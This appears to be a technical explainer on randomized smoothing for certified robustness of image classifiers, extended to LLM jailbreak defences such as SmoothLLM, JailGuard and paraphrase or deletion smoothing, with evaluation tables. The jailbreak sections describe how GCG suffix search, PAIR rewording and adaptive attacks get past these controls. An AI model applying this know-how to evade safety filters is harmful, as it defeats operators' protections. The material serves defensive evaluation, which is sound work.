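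To see why the guarantee holds, think of the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the picture, with 90% of the cloud in the region where the base classifier answers "panda". An attacker who alters the picture moves the centre of the cloud. If the move is short compared with σ, the new cloud overlaps most of the old one, so "panda" can lose only part of its majority. How much it loses depends on the shape of the region. Cohen and colleagues used the reasoning behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the worst shape, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. For a move of length d, the winning label then keeps a share of

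Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

With p_A at 0.9 and σ at 0.5, a change of length 0.3 leaves "panda" with at least 75% of the votes. Its share cannot fall to one half until the change reaches 0.64, the certified radius. This guarantee does not depend on the classifier's internals, so it applies to a network of any size. No larger radius can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone, because for any longer change, some classifier with the same p_A and p_B would switch its answer.

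### Why doubling the noise rarely doubles the radius

Raising σ increases the radius directly, because σ multiplies everything else in the formula, but it also tends to lower p_A, because noisier copies are harder to classify. Suppose the base classifier gives the winning label to 99% of copies at σ = 0.25. The radius is then 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. If doubling σ to 0.5 lowers that share to 90%, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64, which is only about 10% larger.

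If the share had dropped below about 88%, the radius would have shrunk. For a linear classifier, which has one flat boundary, the share drops to exactly that break-even point. Doubling the noise halves Φ⁻¹(p_A), so the certified radius equals the distance from the picture to the boundary, whatever σ is. Input noise therefore can't protect a linear classifier. Extra noise increases the radius only where the nearest wrong answer occupies a narrow spike or pocket, which most of the more widely spread noisy copies miss.

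### Measured accuracy, in 2019 and now

A wrong label can have a large certified radius, so researchers report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test pictures that the system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0, this is ordinary accuracy on unaltered pictures. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

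| Classifier | σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 |
| With a denoiser | 0.5 | 74 | 64 | 52 | 35 | 0 |
| With a denoiser | 1.0 | 56 | 48 | 37 | 29 | 24 |

The 2019 figures come from 500 pictures, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. A low σ gives the best accuracy at short distances but zero accuracy beyond them, while a high σ extends the range but lowers accuracy at shorter distances.

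The last two rows are the baseline in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), taken from work that Carlini and colleagues published in 2023. An image-generation model first removes as much noise as it can from each copy, and a large classifier then labels the cleaned copy. At σ = 0.5, this raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 57% to 74%. It also raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 37% to 52%, which still leaves almost half the test pictures without a correct, certified answer at that radius.

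Noise lowers accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Cohen and colleagues measured 83% accuracy on unaltered pictures at σ = 0.12, 77% at 0.25, 66% at 0.5 and 47% at 1.0. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) measured about 85%, 79% and 67% at the three lower levels, averaged over eight runs. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the accuracy they measured fell only from 99.1% at σ = 0.12 to 98.9% at σ = 0.5. A digit stays legible under noise that hides the difference between a cat and a dog, so a σ that suits one task can't be assumed to suit another.

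Resolution matters for a similar reason. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture can take more noise per pixel before its content disappears. An operator who resizes incoming pictures therefore has to choose σ again.

All these figures assume either a classifier trained on noisy images or a denoiser that cleans the noisy copies before they are classified. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) reports results without such training. In the median ImageNet class, accuracy fell from 78% with no noise to 10% at σ = 0.25 and to zero at σ = 0.5.

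### What a guarantee costs to compute

The system has to estimate p_A from votes, so even a unanimous vote limits the radius it can certify. If all 100 copies get the same label, then at an error allowance of 0.1%, p_A is at least 0.001^(1/100), or 93.3%. That certifies a radius of 1.5σ, even if the classifier would never change its label. Using more copies increases this maximum radius slowly.

| Unanimous copies | Largest certified radius | At σ = 0.25 | At σ = 0.5 |
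|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ | 0.95 | 1.91 |

These ceilings explain the zeros in the accuracy table. They also show that a summary table in the 2019 paper contains an error. It lists 0.5 as the best σ for a radius of 2.0, which is impossible with 100,000 copies. The detailed results in the appendix show that the figure belongs to σ = 1.0.

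Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware, which is too long for most live services. Returning a label without a radius is much faster because it requires only a clear winner in the vote among copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds. Cohen and colleagues measured how much performance drops with fewer copies on ImageNet at σ = 0.25.

| Copies | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained |
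|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Going from 100 copies to 10,000 reduces abstentions by 11 percentage points, but seven of those points become wrong labels and four become correct ones. When the vote is split, the classifier usually gets the picture wrong even with more copies. If a person reviews the abstentions, the 100-copy vote may therefore be better. An operator can run the compute-heavy certification on a test set before launch to choose σ, then use the 100-copy vote in production.

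More accurate methods take longer to process each copy. Sun and colleagues report 14 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture with 10,000 copies on an Nvidia RTX 4090, while Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for 100,000 copies on the older RTX 2080 Ti. Sun's method takes nearly ten times as long per copy, even on a newer card, because each copy passes through a denoiser with 50 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million.

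*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) proposes to replace much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the input. It claims certification almost ten times as fast, and certified accuracy of 85% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1, against 59% for the best earlier method in its comparison. Those radii use the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes without squaring them, so they can't be compared with the figures above. Sampling needs no assumption about the network, whereas a linear approximation can be wrong for just the inputs an attacker looks for. Until others have attacked such a system, an operator should treat its radii as estimates.

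### From a required radius to a noise level

Rearranged, the formula gives the noise needed for a required radius r:

σ = r / Φ⁻¹(p_A)

For a radius of 0.5, σ must be 0.21 if 99% of copies agree and 0.39 if 90% do. Operators can't solve this equation directly because p_A changes with σ, and operators can only find out how by measuring. They can still choose σ with a short procedure.

Choosing the noise level starts with the length of the attack that the system must withstand. This is the least certain step, because the attacker's limit is unknown and "too small for a person to notice" is not a fixed length. A change spread over many values can be long without being visible. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an attack that moves every value by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255 has a length of 1.5.

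The number of copies therefore limits how low σ can be. Certifying a radius of 1.5 requires a σ of at least 0.47 (1.5/3.2) with 10,000 copies and at least 1.0 with 100 copies.

For each remaining noise level, the operator prepares a classifier and measures its certified accuracy at the required radius and its accuracy on unaltered images. In the newer ImageNet figures, σ = 0.5 gives higher accuracy than σ = 1.0 on both measures at every radius in the table up to 1.5. At radius 2.0, only σ = 1.0 has any certified accuracy, so the operator has to decide whether certifying 24% justifies a drop from 74% to 56% in accuracy on unaltered images.

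The choice between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 depends on K, the number from the cost rule that expresses the loss from undefended attacks in units of one wrong answer to a legitimate user. Suppose attacks of length 2.0 succeed on every picture without a correct certified answer. Moving to σ = 1.0 then prevents 24 attacks in 100 but spoils about 18 more legitimate answers in 100, so it is worthwhile if K exceeds 18/24, or roughly 0.8. At the K of 0.1 in the earlier example, 0.5 is the better setting. The assumption is pessimistic because many attacks fail on uncertified pictures, and this could favour either setting.

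An operator with no particular attack in mind might instead maximize the average radius. Mohapatra and colleagues calculated this average for CIFAR-10, counting wrong labels as a radius of zero. It rose from 0.28 at σ = 0.12 to 0.51 at σ = 0.5, hardly changed at σ = 1.0, and fell to 0.32 at σ = 3.0. By that measure, noise above 0.5 brings no benefit. The average for correctly labelled images only kept rising, to 1.80, so a report that leaves out the wrong labels can make heavy noise look better than it is.

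### Classes that shrink

Noise reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others, and average accuracy doesn't show this. Mohapatra and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each CIFAR-10 class. At σ = 0.12, the model recognised 67% of cats and 92% of cars. At σ = 1.0, another model recognised 22% of cats and 68% of ships, its best class.

The cause is the shape of the region each class occupies. Suppose each input is a single number, and a classifier answers "cat" between −1 and 1 and "dog" everywhere else. A noisy copy of an input near the edge of the cat region often lands outside it. At σ = 1, "cat" wins the vote only between about −0.93 and 0.93. At σ = 1.4 the region shrinks to roughly ±0.48, and at σ = 1.5 it disappears, because even an input of exactly 0 gets more votes for "dog". Noise thus shrinks the region of a class surrounded by others and enlarges that of a class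 with open space behind it. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that bounded regions shrink and eventually vanish as σ grows, and that regions open on one side can also shrink. Training on noisy images reduces the damage but doesn't necessarily remove it.

This can defeat the purpose of a security control. If the class that shrinks is "weapon" in a luggage scanner, a higher σ improves the overall robustness figures while the scanner misses more weapons, even when no one is attacking it. An operator should therefore set a minimum accuracy for each class that matters and reject any σ that puts a class below its minimum.

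### A separate noise level for each input

A picture far from any decision boundary could tolerate more noise than average, and one close to a boundary needs less, so using the same noise level σ for both seems wasteful. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) adjust σ for each picture in small steps that increase its certified radius. They chose 0.37 instead of the standard 0.5 for one picture, and 0.42 instead of 0.25 for another. They report that this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 40% to 48% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 54% on ImageNet, without retraining any model. Training with individual noise levels raised it further, to 50% and 58%.

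This method invalidates the guarantee when used on its own. The proof assumes that the same σ is used for the original picture and the altered one. If the system chooses σ from the picture, the altered picture can get a different σ, and the radius computed for the original no longer applies to it. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a fix. Súkeník and colleagues found that several other papers had claimed certified radii for individual noise levels without a valid proof.

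Súkeník and colleagues showed that a slight difference in σ can undermine the guarantee when inputs have many values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. At σ = 0.5 the total length of the noise is nearly always close to 27.7, and at σ = 0.475 it is close to 26.3, with a typical variation of only about 0.35. The two sets of noisy pictures therefore form thin shells that barely overlap, even around the same picture, and the guarantee depends on overlap. For a CIFAR-10 picture with p_A = 0.999, their proof method can certify nothing if σ at the altered picture is below 95.3% of σ at the original. For ImageNet the limit is 99.4%.

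Researchers have tried several ways to restore the guarantee. Alfarra and colleagues store every picture the system has labelled, with its label and certified region. A new picture that falls inside a stored region takes that region's label. This ensures that the regions are consistent, but a picture's label can now depend on the order in which pictures arrive. An attacker who submits an altered picture before the genuine one could cause both to get the wrong label. Alfarra and colleagues report that regions with different labels never overlapped in their experiments, but these used ordinary test pictures, not ones designed to produce overlaps.

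Súkeník and colleagues let σ vary by only 1% or 2% for each unit of distance, which is slow enough to preserve the guarantee. Their certified accuracy was higher than with a constant σ at low noise levels but generally lower at higher ones, and numerical problems kept the method from working on ImageNet. They concluded that individual noise levels have limited potential.

A third approach protects the choice of σ. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, train a network to pick σ, run it on many noisy copies of the image and take the median σ. They then work out the range of σ that an attacker could cause and give the image the smallest radius found across that range. The radius is zero if any σ in the range leads to a wrong label or an abstention.

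Sun and colleagues allow only a few noise levels (σ), such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and choose among them by a smoothed vote with its own certified radius. σ cannot change within that radius, so the ordinary guarantee applies to the label, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. They proved that this is enough, using a different kind of proof from the one that led Súkeník and colleagues to their strict limits. The error allowance covers both the vote on σ and the vote on the label, and certification takes about 60% longer.

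This repair is sound, but the gain is smaller than you would expect from the paper's headline figures. Sun and colleagues report relative improvements of 16% to 20% on CIFAR-10 over another method that also varies σ. In their tables, a constant σ of 0.5 often does better than both methods.

| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.25 | r = 1.75 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
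| Constant σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| σ chosen per picture | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

The last row even has an advantage, because Sun and colleagues adapted its classifier to the chosen noise levels and left the classifier in the other rows unchanged. On ImageNet, the constant σ of 0.5 also performs best at every radius they list from 0.5 to 1.5. Individual noise levels help an operator who wants some protection against large changes without the heavy losses of σ = 1.0, but one who needs a specific radius will usually do better with a single well-chosen σ.

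### Inputs other than pictures

The proof applies to any numerical input, not just pixels, provided that the numbers share a scale. Noise of 0.25 is large for a feature that runs from 0 to 1 but makes no difference to a byte count in the thousands, so the operator has to rescale the features before choosing σ.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the method to records of network traffic, with σ = 0.25 and 20 noisy copies per record. In every test, the share of records that withstood an attack was higher than the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. Some gap is expected because certified accuracy should be a lower limit, and part of it comes from certifying with only 200 copies. But the tests used attacks built against a different model. An adaptive attacker, who would target the smoothed system directly,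 might close some of the gap.

A tiny change to a photograph of a cat leaves it a photograph of a cat, so the system's answer should stay the same. In a traffic record or a loan application, however, a modest change to one number can turn a harmless case into a harmful one. If that change falls within the certified radius, the smoothed system will give both cases the same answer.

### Attacks outside the guarantee

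Certified radii on ImageNet rarely exceed 3, and many attacks make changes much longer than that. A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels covers 7,500 colour values, and changing each by half the range gives a change of length 43. Slightly moving or rotating the whole picture can alter almost every value, so these changes are long too, even though a person would call the result the same picture. Raising σ to cover such changes isn't realistic, because a radius of 43 with 100,000 copies would require a σ above 11, which would destroy the picture. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, describes the guarantee as one against additive changes, meaning numbers added to the input values. The guarantee doesn't cover a different object in front of the camera or a genuine picture with a misleading meaning.

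Attackers can also do damage inside the certified radius. The winner can't change there, but the vote can become close enough that the system abstains. For example, a picture with p_A = 0.9 at σ = 0.5 has a certified radius of 0.64. In the worst case, a change of length 0.42 can cut the winner's share to 67% of the votes, where a system with 100 copies abstains about half the time. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

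## Noise on text prompts, and comparing outputs with and without distortion

Pixel values are numbers, so a system can add 0.1 to one and get a slightly different picture. Text has no equivalent small step. Computers store letters as numbers too, but letters with neighbouring numbers don't have similar meanings, and moving the first letter of "cat" one place along the alphabet gives "dat". The Gaussian noise used for images therefore can't be added directly to a prompt. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and noise could be added there, but an operator who rents a model over the internet usually can't access that step. Any operator can change some of the prompt's characters, and the share changed then replaces σ as the setting.

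### Voting over altered prompts

The best-known control of this kind comes from Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*. They designed it against GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a program that searches for a string of characters which makes a model comply when it follows a forbidden request. The string is usually nonsense. SmoothLLM has three settings: the share of characters changed q, the number of copies N, and the share of votes needed to win, normally one half. For each prompt, the system

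1. makes N copies and randomly changes q of the characters in each;
2. runs the model on every copy;
3. uses a judge, which is a simple program or another model, to mark each answer as a jailbreak or not;
4. takes a vote and returns a random answer from the winning side.

The changes can take three forms. A swap replaces scattered characters, a patch replaces one unbroken run, and an insertion adds new characters at scattered places. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the system has no information about whether there is an attack string or where it starts. In the tests on Llama 2, attack prompts averaged 168 characters, including 96 in the attack string. At q = 10%, a swap changes 16 characters in a prompt of that length, about nine of them inside the string.

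For GCG, the judge was a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Any answer without one of these phrases counted as a jailbreak, including an ordinary answer to an ordinary question. This doesn't harm the user, who then receives one of those answers, so in practice the vote decides between answering and refusing. But it distorts the measurements at heavy noise. Robey and colleagues noticed that with few copies, raising q to 20% sometimes increased the attack success rate. The model was replying that the question contained unrelated words, and these replies counted as successful attacks because they contained no refusal phrase.

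### Results on the models of 2023

Without a control, GCG succeeded in 98% of attempts on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open models of the time. With swaps and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies at q = 10% cut the rates to about 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2.

The results were weaker against PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which a second language model keeps rewording a forbidden request until the target complies. This table gives attack success rates (%) on a common set of harmful requests, with ten copies and q = 5%.

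| Attack | Control | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PAIR | None | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81 | 4 | 15 | 43 |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |

A perplexity filter stopped GCG attacks as well as SmoothLLM did, and it scores the prompt only once, while SmoothLLM generates ten answers. The extra answers are therefore justified only if they help enough against PAIR attacks, and SmoothLLM still let through almost half of those on Vicuna and a quarter of those on GPT-4.

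The noise lowered performance on ordinary tasks, a loss Robey and colleagues call modest. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, using 20 copies of each prompt with patches at q = 5% lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Swaps, which worked better against GCG, lowered accuracy further, to 64.3% and 66.1%. PIQA offers two answers per question, so guessing scores 50%, and swaps removed about half of Llama 2's advantage over guessing.

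The loss is harder to see on their other two question-answering tests. OpenBookQA has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Llama 2 scored 33.8% without noise and between 23% and 29% at q = 5%, so the noise removed most or all of its advantage over guessing. ToxiGen has two options, and both models scored only slightly above 50% without noise, so they had little accuracy above chance to lose. An operator who wants to know how noise affects customers needs a test on which the model scores well without noise.

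### How much the vote adds

Let b be the probability that one altered copy defeats the attack. If the copies are independent, the probability that the vote defeats it is

Σ C(N, t) · bᵗ · (1 − b)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies and b = 0.8, exactly three copies defeat the attack 20% of the time, exactly four 41% and all five 33%. Together that makes 94%, so five copies do considerably better than one. At other values of b, the vote helps less or does damage.

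| Chance that one copy defeats the attack | 5 copies | 11 copies | 21 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 75% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 25% | 17% |

Voting across altered copies amplifies whatever result a single copy gives most of the time. If b is below 0.5, adding copies makes the attack more likely to succeed, and the operator pays for another model call with each one. It makes sense to measure b on single altered copies first and add more only if b is well above 0.5.

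When the number of copies is even, a tie blocks the attack, so with two copies a single refusal is enough. At b = 0.4, two copies therefore stop 64% of attacks, twice as many as five copies do. The same rule means that, with two copies, one mistaken refusal is enough to turn away a customer.

The formula also assumes that b is the same for every attack, but experiments usually report an average. Suppose 80% of attack prompts fail on every altered copy and 20% survive on every copy. The average b is 0.8, but the vote stops 80% of attacks however many copies the operator uses, because the copies of one prompt succeed or fail together. The 94% in the table is therefore the best case for five copies, when all the variation comes from the random changes.

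Extra copies add more expense than delay. On an Nvidia A100, Robey and colleagues needed 3.7 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten, because the processor handles the copies together. But the copies use capacity that could serve other customers. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, running ten copies of every message takes 100,000 model calls per attack. An operator could instead reserve the vote for messages flagged by a detector that uses less computation.

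### A guarantee and its revision

SmoothLLM came with a mathematical guarantee that depends on the assumption that an attack string fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. The probability b then follows from counting how often random changes alter at least k of the string's characters.

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attack success rate fell steeply over the first few changed characters and then levelled off above zero, so there was no number of changes k at which attacks stopped working. They instead made the weaker assumption that once at least k characters of the string have changed, the attack succeeds with a probability of at most ε. The operator chooses ε and reads k off a curve fitted to test results.

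Their worked example starts from an organisation that wants to stop 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts an ε of 5%. For swaps, the fitted success rate after k changes is

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which drops below 5% at k = 6. In a 240-character prompt with a 100-character attack string, q = 10% changes 24 characters, about ten of them in the string. Kumarappan and Mehrotra conclude that ten copies are typically sufficient.

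Far fewer copies would be enough under the paper's own formula. The chance of hitting the string at least six times is 97.8%, and multiplying this by 0.95 gives a b of at least 0.93. Two copies then stop 99.5% of attacks and three stop 98.6%, both above the target. The form of the noise matters more than the number of copies. The paper's fitted curve for patches requires 28 changed characters for an ε of 5%, but q = 10% allows only 24.

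The revised guarantee is more believable than the original, but it still applies an average to individual prompts. The curve shows how often attacks succeed across many prompts, while the formula requires the rate for the particular prompt received. If the remaining 5% consists of a few attack strings that still work after almost any change, extra copies won't stop them. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only models with seven billion parameters and caution that an operator must refit the curve for each model and type of attack. A certified radius for an image doesn't depend on a fitted curve, because its proof holds for any attack up to the stated length.

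### Why persuasion survives spelling mistakes

A GCG string depends on an exact sequence of characters, so changing a few of them is usually enough to stop it from working. PAIR's prompts work through their meaning. A request framed as a scene from a novel is still recognizable as one with 5% of its letters changed, because language models can interpret text with typos much as people do.

More noise doesn't solve this, because noise strong enough to hide the meaning of a persuasive prompt would also hide the meaning of everybody else's messages. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that as they changed more characters, PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher value.

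Many of the PAIR prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 probably contained odd text, which would explain why SmoothLLM did unusually well there, cutting PAIR's success rate from 76% to 12%. The perplexity filter also cut the rate, to 15%, and fluent prompts should pass such a filter.

In 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on persuasive prompts with six models. The average attack success rate was 13.33% without it and 15.17% with it. They attribute this to b being close to zero for these prompts, which makes the vote repeat what the model would have done anyway. Results differed greatly between models, which they take as a sign that the model's own safety training decides the outcome.

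Other recent evaluations differ on how well SmoothLLM works, largely because they use different attacks. *SecurityLingua* (2025), which proposes a rival control, reports that SmoothLLM lowered the average attack success rate from 35% to 7%, compared with 21% for a perplexity filter. SmoothLLM also rejected about 4% of queries in its tests of ordinary use. Attacks based on random search often got through, although Robey's team had reported near-zero success for them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, tested nine attacks on Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. SmoothLLM let through 20% on average, but the rate for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 60%, so an operator who knows only the average could badly misjudge the protection against the attacks they face.

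Noise can also make a model less safe. In another test in *SoK*, SmoothLLM raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 8% to 10% and the attack success rate from 2.5% to 8%. One plausible cause of the higher attack success rate is that random changes sometimes garble the word that would have made the model refuse.

Attackers can also target the whole defended system, including the vote across altered copies of the prompt. PAIR can do this because it needs only the system's answers, which it uses to reword a request until the system complies. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which proposes a successor to SmoothLLM, measured success rates between 8% and 60% for such attacks on SmoothLLM.

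### Rewording or deleting instead of misspelling

If misspellings leave a prompt's meaning intact, a defender can try changing whole words and sentences. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps the vote but replaces random character changes with ones that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases, and trains a small network to choose among them. In tests on three models and three attacks, it reports a better balance between protection and ordinary performance than earlier controls.

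Paraphrasing a prompt avoids damage to spelling, but it may drop the detail that shows a request to be harmless. In the tests in *SoK*, a control that only paraphrases prompts raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 8% to 33%, far more than SmoothLLM did. A faithful paraphrase also preserves any persuasive argument in the prompt, which limits what this control can remove.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes to delete most of the prompt instead. Its classifier sees only a random handful of the prompt's meaningful tokens, labels it safe or harmful, and repeats this for many handfuls before taking a vote. The certified radius is a number of edited tokens. If a prompt has n tokens, the attacker has edited r of them and each sample keeps k, the chance that a sample contains no edited token is

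C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

If a prompt has 100 tokens and each sample keeps five, 95% of samples will exclude a single edited token, but only 32% will exclude all of 20 edited tokens. Keeping fewer tokens raises both percentages but makes it harder for the classifier to determine the prompt's meaning. The framework uses a grid search on test prompts to find the best number of tokens to keep.

Its guarantee needs correction before anyone relies on it. In the same example, 12 edits affect 48% of the samples. The paper's condition would then certify any majority, even though an attacker who controls 48% of the votes can overturn a 60–40 result. A safe condition requires the winner's lead to exceed twice the share of affected samples. Even a correct radius would hardly apply to persuasion, since a prompt an attacker wrote from scratch has no clean original from which to count edits.

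### Flagging inputs whose answers change

All these controls give the user an answer based on a damaged input. OWASP suggests comparing the output for the original input with the output for a distorted copy. This comparison becomes a detector once the operator sets a threshold for how much the outputs may differ, with the difference serving as an anomaly score.

Xu, Evans and Qi developed this design for images in *Feature Squeezing* (2017). Their distortions, called squeezers, remove detail instead of adding noise. One squeezer reduces the number of shades each colour value can take. For example, rounding every value in a black-and-white image of a digit to 0 or 1 erases a change of 0.3 to a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Other squeezers replace each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood or average it with similar patches elsewhere in the image.

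The classifier gives each class a probability, and the score is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities before and after squeezing (the ℓ1 distance). It ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and of another afterwards. If squeezing changes the prediction for a picture from 90% gibbon and 10% panda to 20% gibbon and 80% panda, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

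Xu and colleagues set the threshold by scoring legitimate pictures and choosing a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded, an early example of a false-positive budget.

The strength of the distortion and the threshold depend on each other, as the colour-reduction results on CIFAR-10 illustrate. The original pictures have 256 shades per colour.

| Shades kept | Threshold for 5% false positives | Detection rate |
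|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.33 | 31% |
| 16 | 0.79 | 45% |
| 8 | 1.78 | 41% |
| 2 | 1.9997 | 1% |

With 32 shades, ordinary pictures barely change and the threshold can be low, but many attacks still work after the squeezing. With two shades, so many ordinary pictures change class that the threshold has to be almost at the maximum, and hardly any attack exceeds it. The best setting is in between, and an operator can find it only by recomputing the threshold for each strength.

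An operator rarely knows which attack to expect, so Xu and colleagues applied two or three squeezers to each image and used the highest score. They tested the combinations on up to eleven attacks.

| Pictures | Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 85% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 86% | 8.3% |

On new ImageNet pictures, the false-positive rate exceeded the 5% budget by more than three percentage points, so a threshold that meets a budget on one sample may exceed it on another. Detection rates also varied widely between attacks. The fast method by Goodfellow and his co-authors, the oldest gradient attack in the test, was the hardest to detect, with 21% caught on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues suspect that it makes larger changes than newer attacks do, and that squeezing removes only small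 ones. They also report that squeezing's measured protection fell in later tests with attackers who knew about it.

Comparing outputs harms legitimate use much less than distorting every input, because the system keeps the undistorted answer whenever the outputs agree. In Xu's tests, median smoothing on its own lowered ImageNet accuracy from 69.7% to 65.4%. When the outputs disagree and a picture is flagged, OWASP suggests using the answer to the distorted input, so that a false positive may still get a usable answer. The combined detector runs the classifier three or four times per picture, compared with a hundred or more times for randomized smoothing, but it offers no certified radius.

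### Comparing a chatbot's answers

Chatbot outputs are harder to compare because two good answers to the same question can use entirely different words. *JailGuard* (2023) therefore compares meanings. It creates several variants of a prompt, runs the chatbot on each, and uses a language-processing tool to score how similar the answers are. It converts these scores into a measure of divergence and flags the prompt if any two answers diverge by more than a threshold. The idea is that the chatbot will comply with some variants of a jailbreak and refuse others, whereas its answers to a harmless question will agree. If a persuasive prompt works on every variant, those answers also agree, so JailGuard fails to detect it, and SmoothLLM's vote fails for the same reason.

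SmoothLLM can also return the answer to the original, undistorted prompt. Robey and colleagues tried a variant that, as they describe it, does this unless every altered copy produces a jailbreak. They report that ordinary performance matched that of the unprotected model, while GCG succeeded in at most 2% of attempts. The rule as written can't have produced the second result, because when a brittle attack works on the original prompt but fails on the copies, the rule returns the harmful original answer. On Vicuna, the success rate should have stayed near the unprotected 58%. A safe version would also check the original answer and return it only when it agrees with the answers to the copies.

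The threshold also depends on what people ask the chatbot. According to *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), JailGuard's default threshold is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images. A chatbot that looks up delivery dates should give nearly the same answer to every variant of a prompt, but one that writes bedtime stories will give a different story each time. The same default could therefore flag far more of the storytelling chatbot's legitimate users.

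## Choosing an anomaly threshold from legitimate data

A default threshold may not suit a particular chatbot's users, so an operator does better to compute one from examples of its own legitimate traffic, called the calibration set. The simplest method is to set the threshold so that the share of these examples scoring above it equals the false-positive budget. Xu and colleagues used this method for pictures, and Tehabsim and colleagues used it for their jailbreak detectors. One of Tehabsim and colleagues' calibration sets has 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. With a 5% budget, ten of the 200 prompts may score above the threshold, so the threshold is the eleventh-highest score. With a 1% budget, it is the third-highest.

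The calibration examples must not come from the detector's training data. Detectors tend to give low scores to the legitimate examples they were trained on, so a threshold computed from those examples would be too low and would flag too many new customers.

### Why the simple threshold misses its target

A threshold set at the third-highest of 200 scores depends on a few unusual prompts, and another 200 prompts would give a different threshold. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, measured how often such a threshold exceeds its false-positive limit. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 1,000 examples each, about half of them legitimate. Because they knew the distributions the examples came from, they could calculate the true false-positive rate of any threshold. In each data set they chose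 the lowest threshold that kept the measured rate at or below 5%. The true rate was above 5% in about half the data sets. Averaging the measured rate over five parts of the data, a common precaution, didn't help.

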